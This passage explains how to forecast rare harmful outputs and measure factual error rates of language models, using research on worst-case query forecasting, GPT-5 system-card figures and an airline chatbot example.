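Developers may also want to predict how bad the worst case will be among many more queries than they can test. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people use these models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent. Jones and colleagues try to forecast such events from how the risk grows with the number of queries in a small test.

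Jones and colleagues first estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be one in 10,000 even if the behaviour never appears in a handful of attempts. They then examine how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the probability threshold that one query in n exceeds. They find that −ln Q(n) roughly follows a power law, so −ln Q(n) shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

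For example, suppose that −ln Q is 9 for 100 queries and 6 for 1,000, a reduction of a third. The method would predict 4 for 10,000 queries and about 2.7 for 100,000. These four values correspond to probabilities of 0.01, 0.25, 1.8 and 6.9 per cent. So even if the worst query in a test of 1,000 had a probability of only about 0.25 per cent, the method would predict much riskier queries in a larger deployment.

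Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using several Claude models from 2024. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, and 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this task, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

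The forecasts rely on the ten highest probabilities in the test, so an unusual sample can distort them. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment. They suggest that the same line could be extended to billions of queries, but they didn't test forecasts for deployments more than 1,000 times as large as the test.

Extending the method to factual errors would raise a further problem. The method works when riskier queries differ from safer ones by degrees, so that small error probabilities in the test signal larger ones later. A chatbot that has learned a false rule about cellos may be wrong about them every time but right every time about guitars and violins. Its answers about guitars and violins would then show no sign of the error.

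### Error rates on real traffic

A published error rate means little unless we know what it counts. Suppose that 2 per cent of a chatbot's factual claims are wrong, that each answer contains ten claims, and that each conversation contains four answers. If the errors are independent, 18 per cent of answers and 55 per cent of conversations contain at least one. If the errors cluster, fewer answers and conversations are affected. All three percentages describe the same chatbot, so a company could truthfully advertise only the 2 per cent figure.

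OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published with the model in August 2025, gives two of these measures for prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. The models could search the web. Another language model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in their answers and checked them.

| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |
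| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The first column includes minor errors and the second doesn't, so we can't calculate one from the other. o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same share of wrong claims, but o3 had slightly more answers with a major error. Human reviewers agreed with the grader on only 75 per cent of the claims they checked. OpenAI found that the grader was often right when the two disagreed, but rates as low as 5 per cent are still considerably uncertain. Newer models have replaced all four, so the table is more useful as an example of how to measure errors than as a guide to current performance.

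Some of the very low error rates in system cards measure something other than factual errors. Kim and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that 99.9441 per cent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's replies on an internal safety test contained no violation, which leaves 559 failures per million. The test also isn't a sample of ordinary conversations.

### Why a rate from one use may not apply to another

A model's error rate depends on its inputs, its tools and the standard for judging its answers. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about conventional software, noting that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. They knew of no way to predict its reliability in a new environment from tests in an old one.

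A language model's failure rate can vary widely even between similar tasks. On the problems of Kim and colleagues, all of them school maths, the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ranged from 0.033 to 2.59 per cent, a factor of almost 80. It can also be hard to tell from ordinary scores which model fails less often. On one problem, all three models were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but the Qwen model failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss.

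Differences between fields are even larger. METR (2026) notes that time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models have poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. An airline that chose an agent for its programming ability could therefore find it much less reliable at clicking through an old booking system.

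The airline therefore can't use an error rate measured on ChatGPT traffic to work out how often its own chatbot will be wrong. Its passengers ask different questions, its chatbot relies on a rulebook instead of the open web, and an answer that is true of most airlines may be false of this one. The airline may also use the prompt to instruct the chatbot to refer doubtful cases to staff, which changes how many questions it answers and so how many it gets wrong.

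The airline can measure its own error rate at moderate cost. If staff check 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and find errors in 20, the true rate is probably between about 1.2 and 3.1 per cent. A random sample of this size would contain few questions about travel documents, where errors are expensive, so the staff should check extra conversations on that topic and give them less weight in the overall estimate. They will have to repeat the check when the supplier updates the model, when the airline changes its rules, or when passengers begin to ask about something new.
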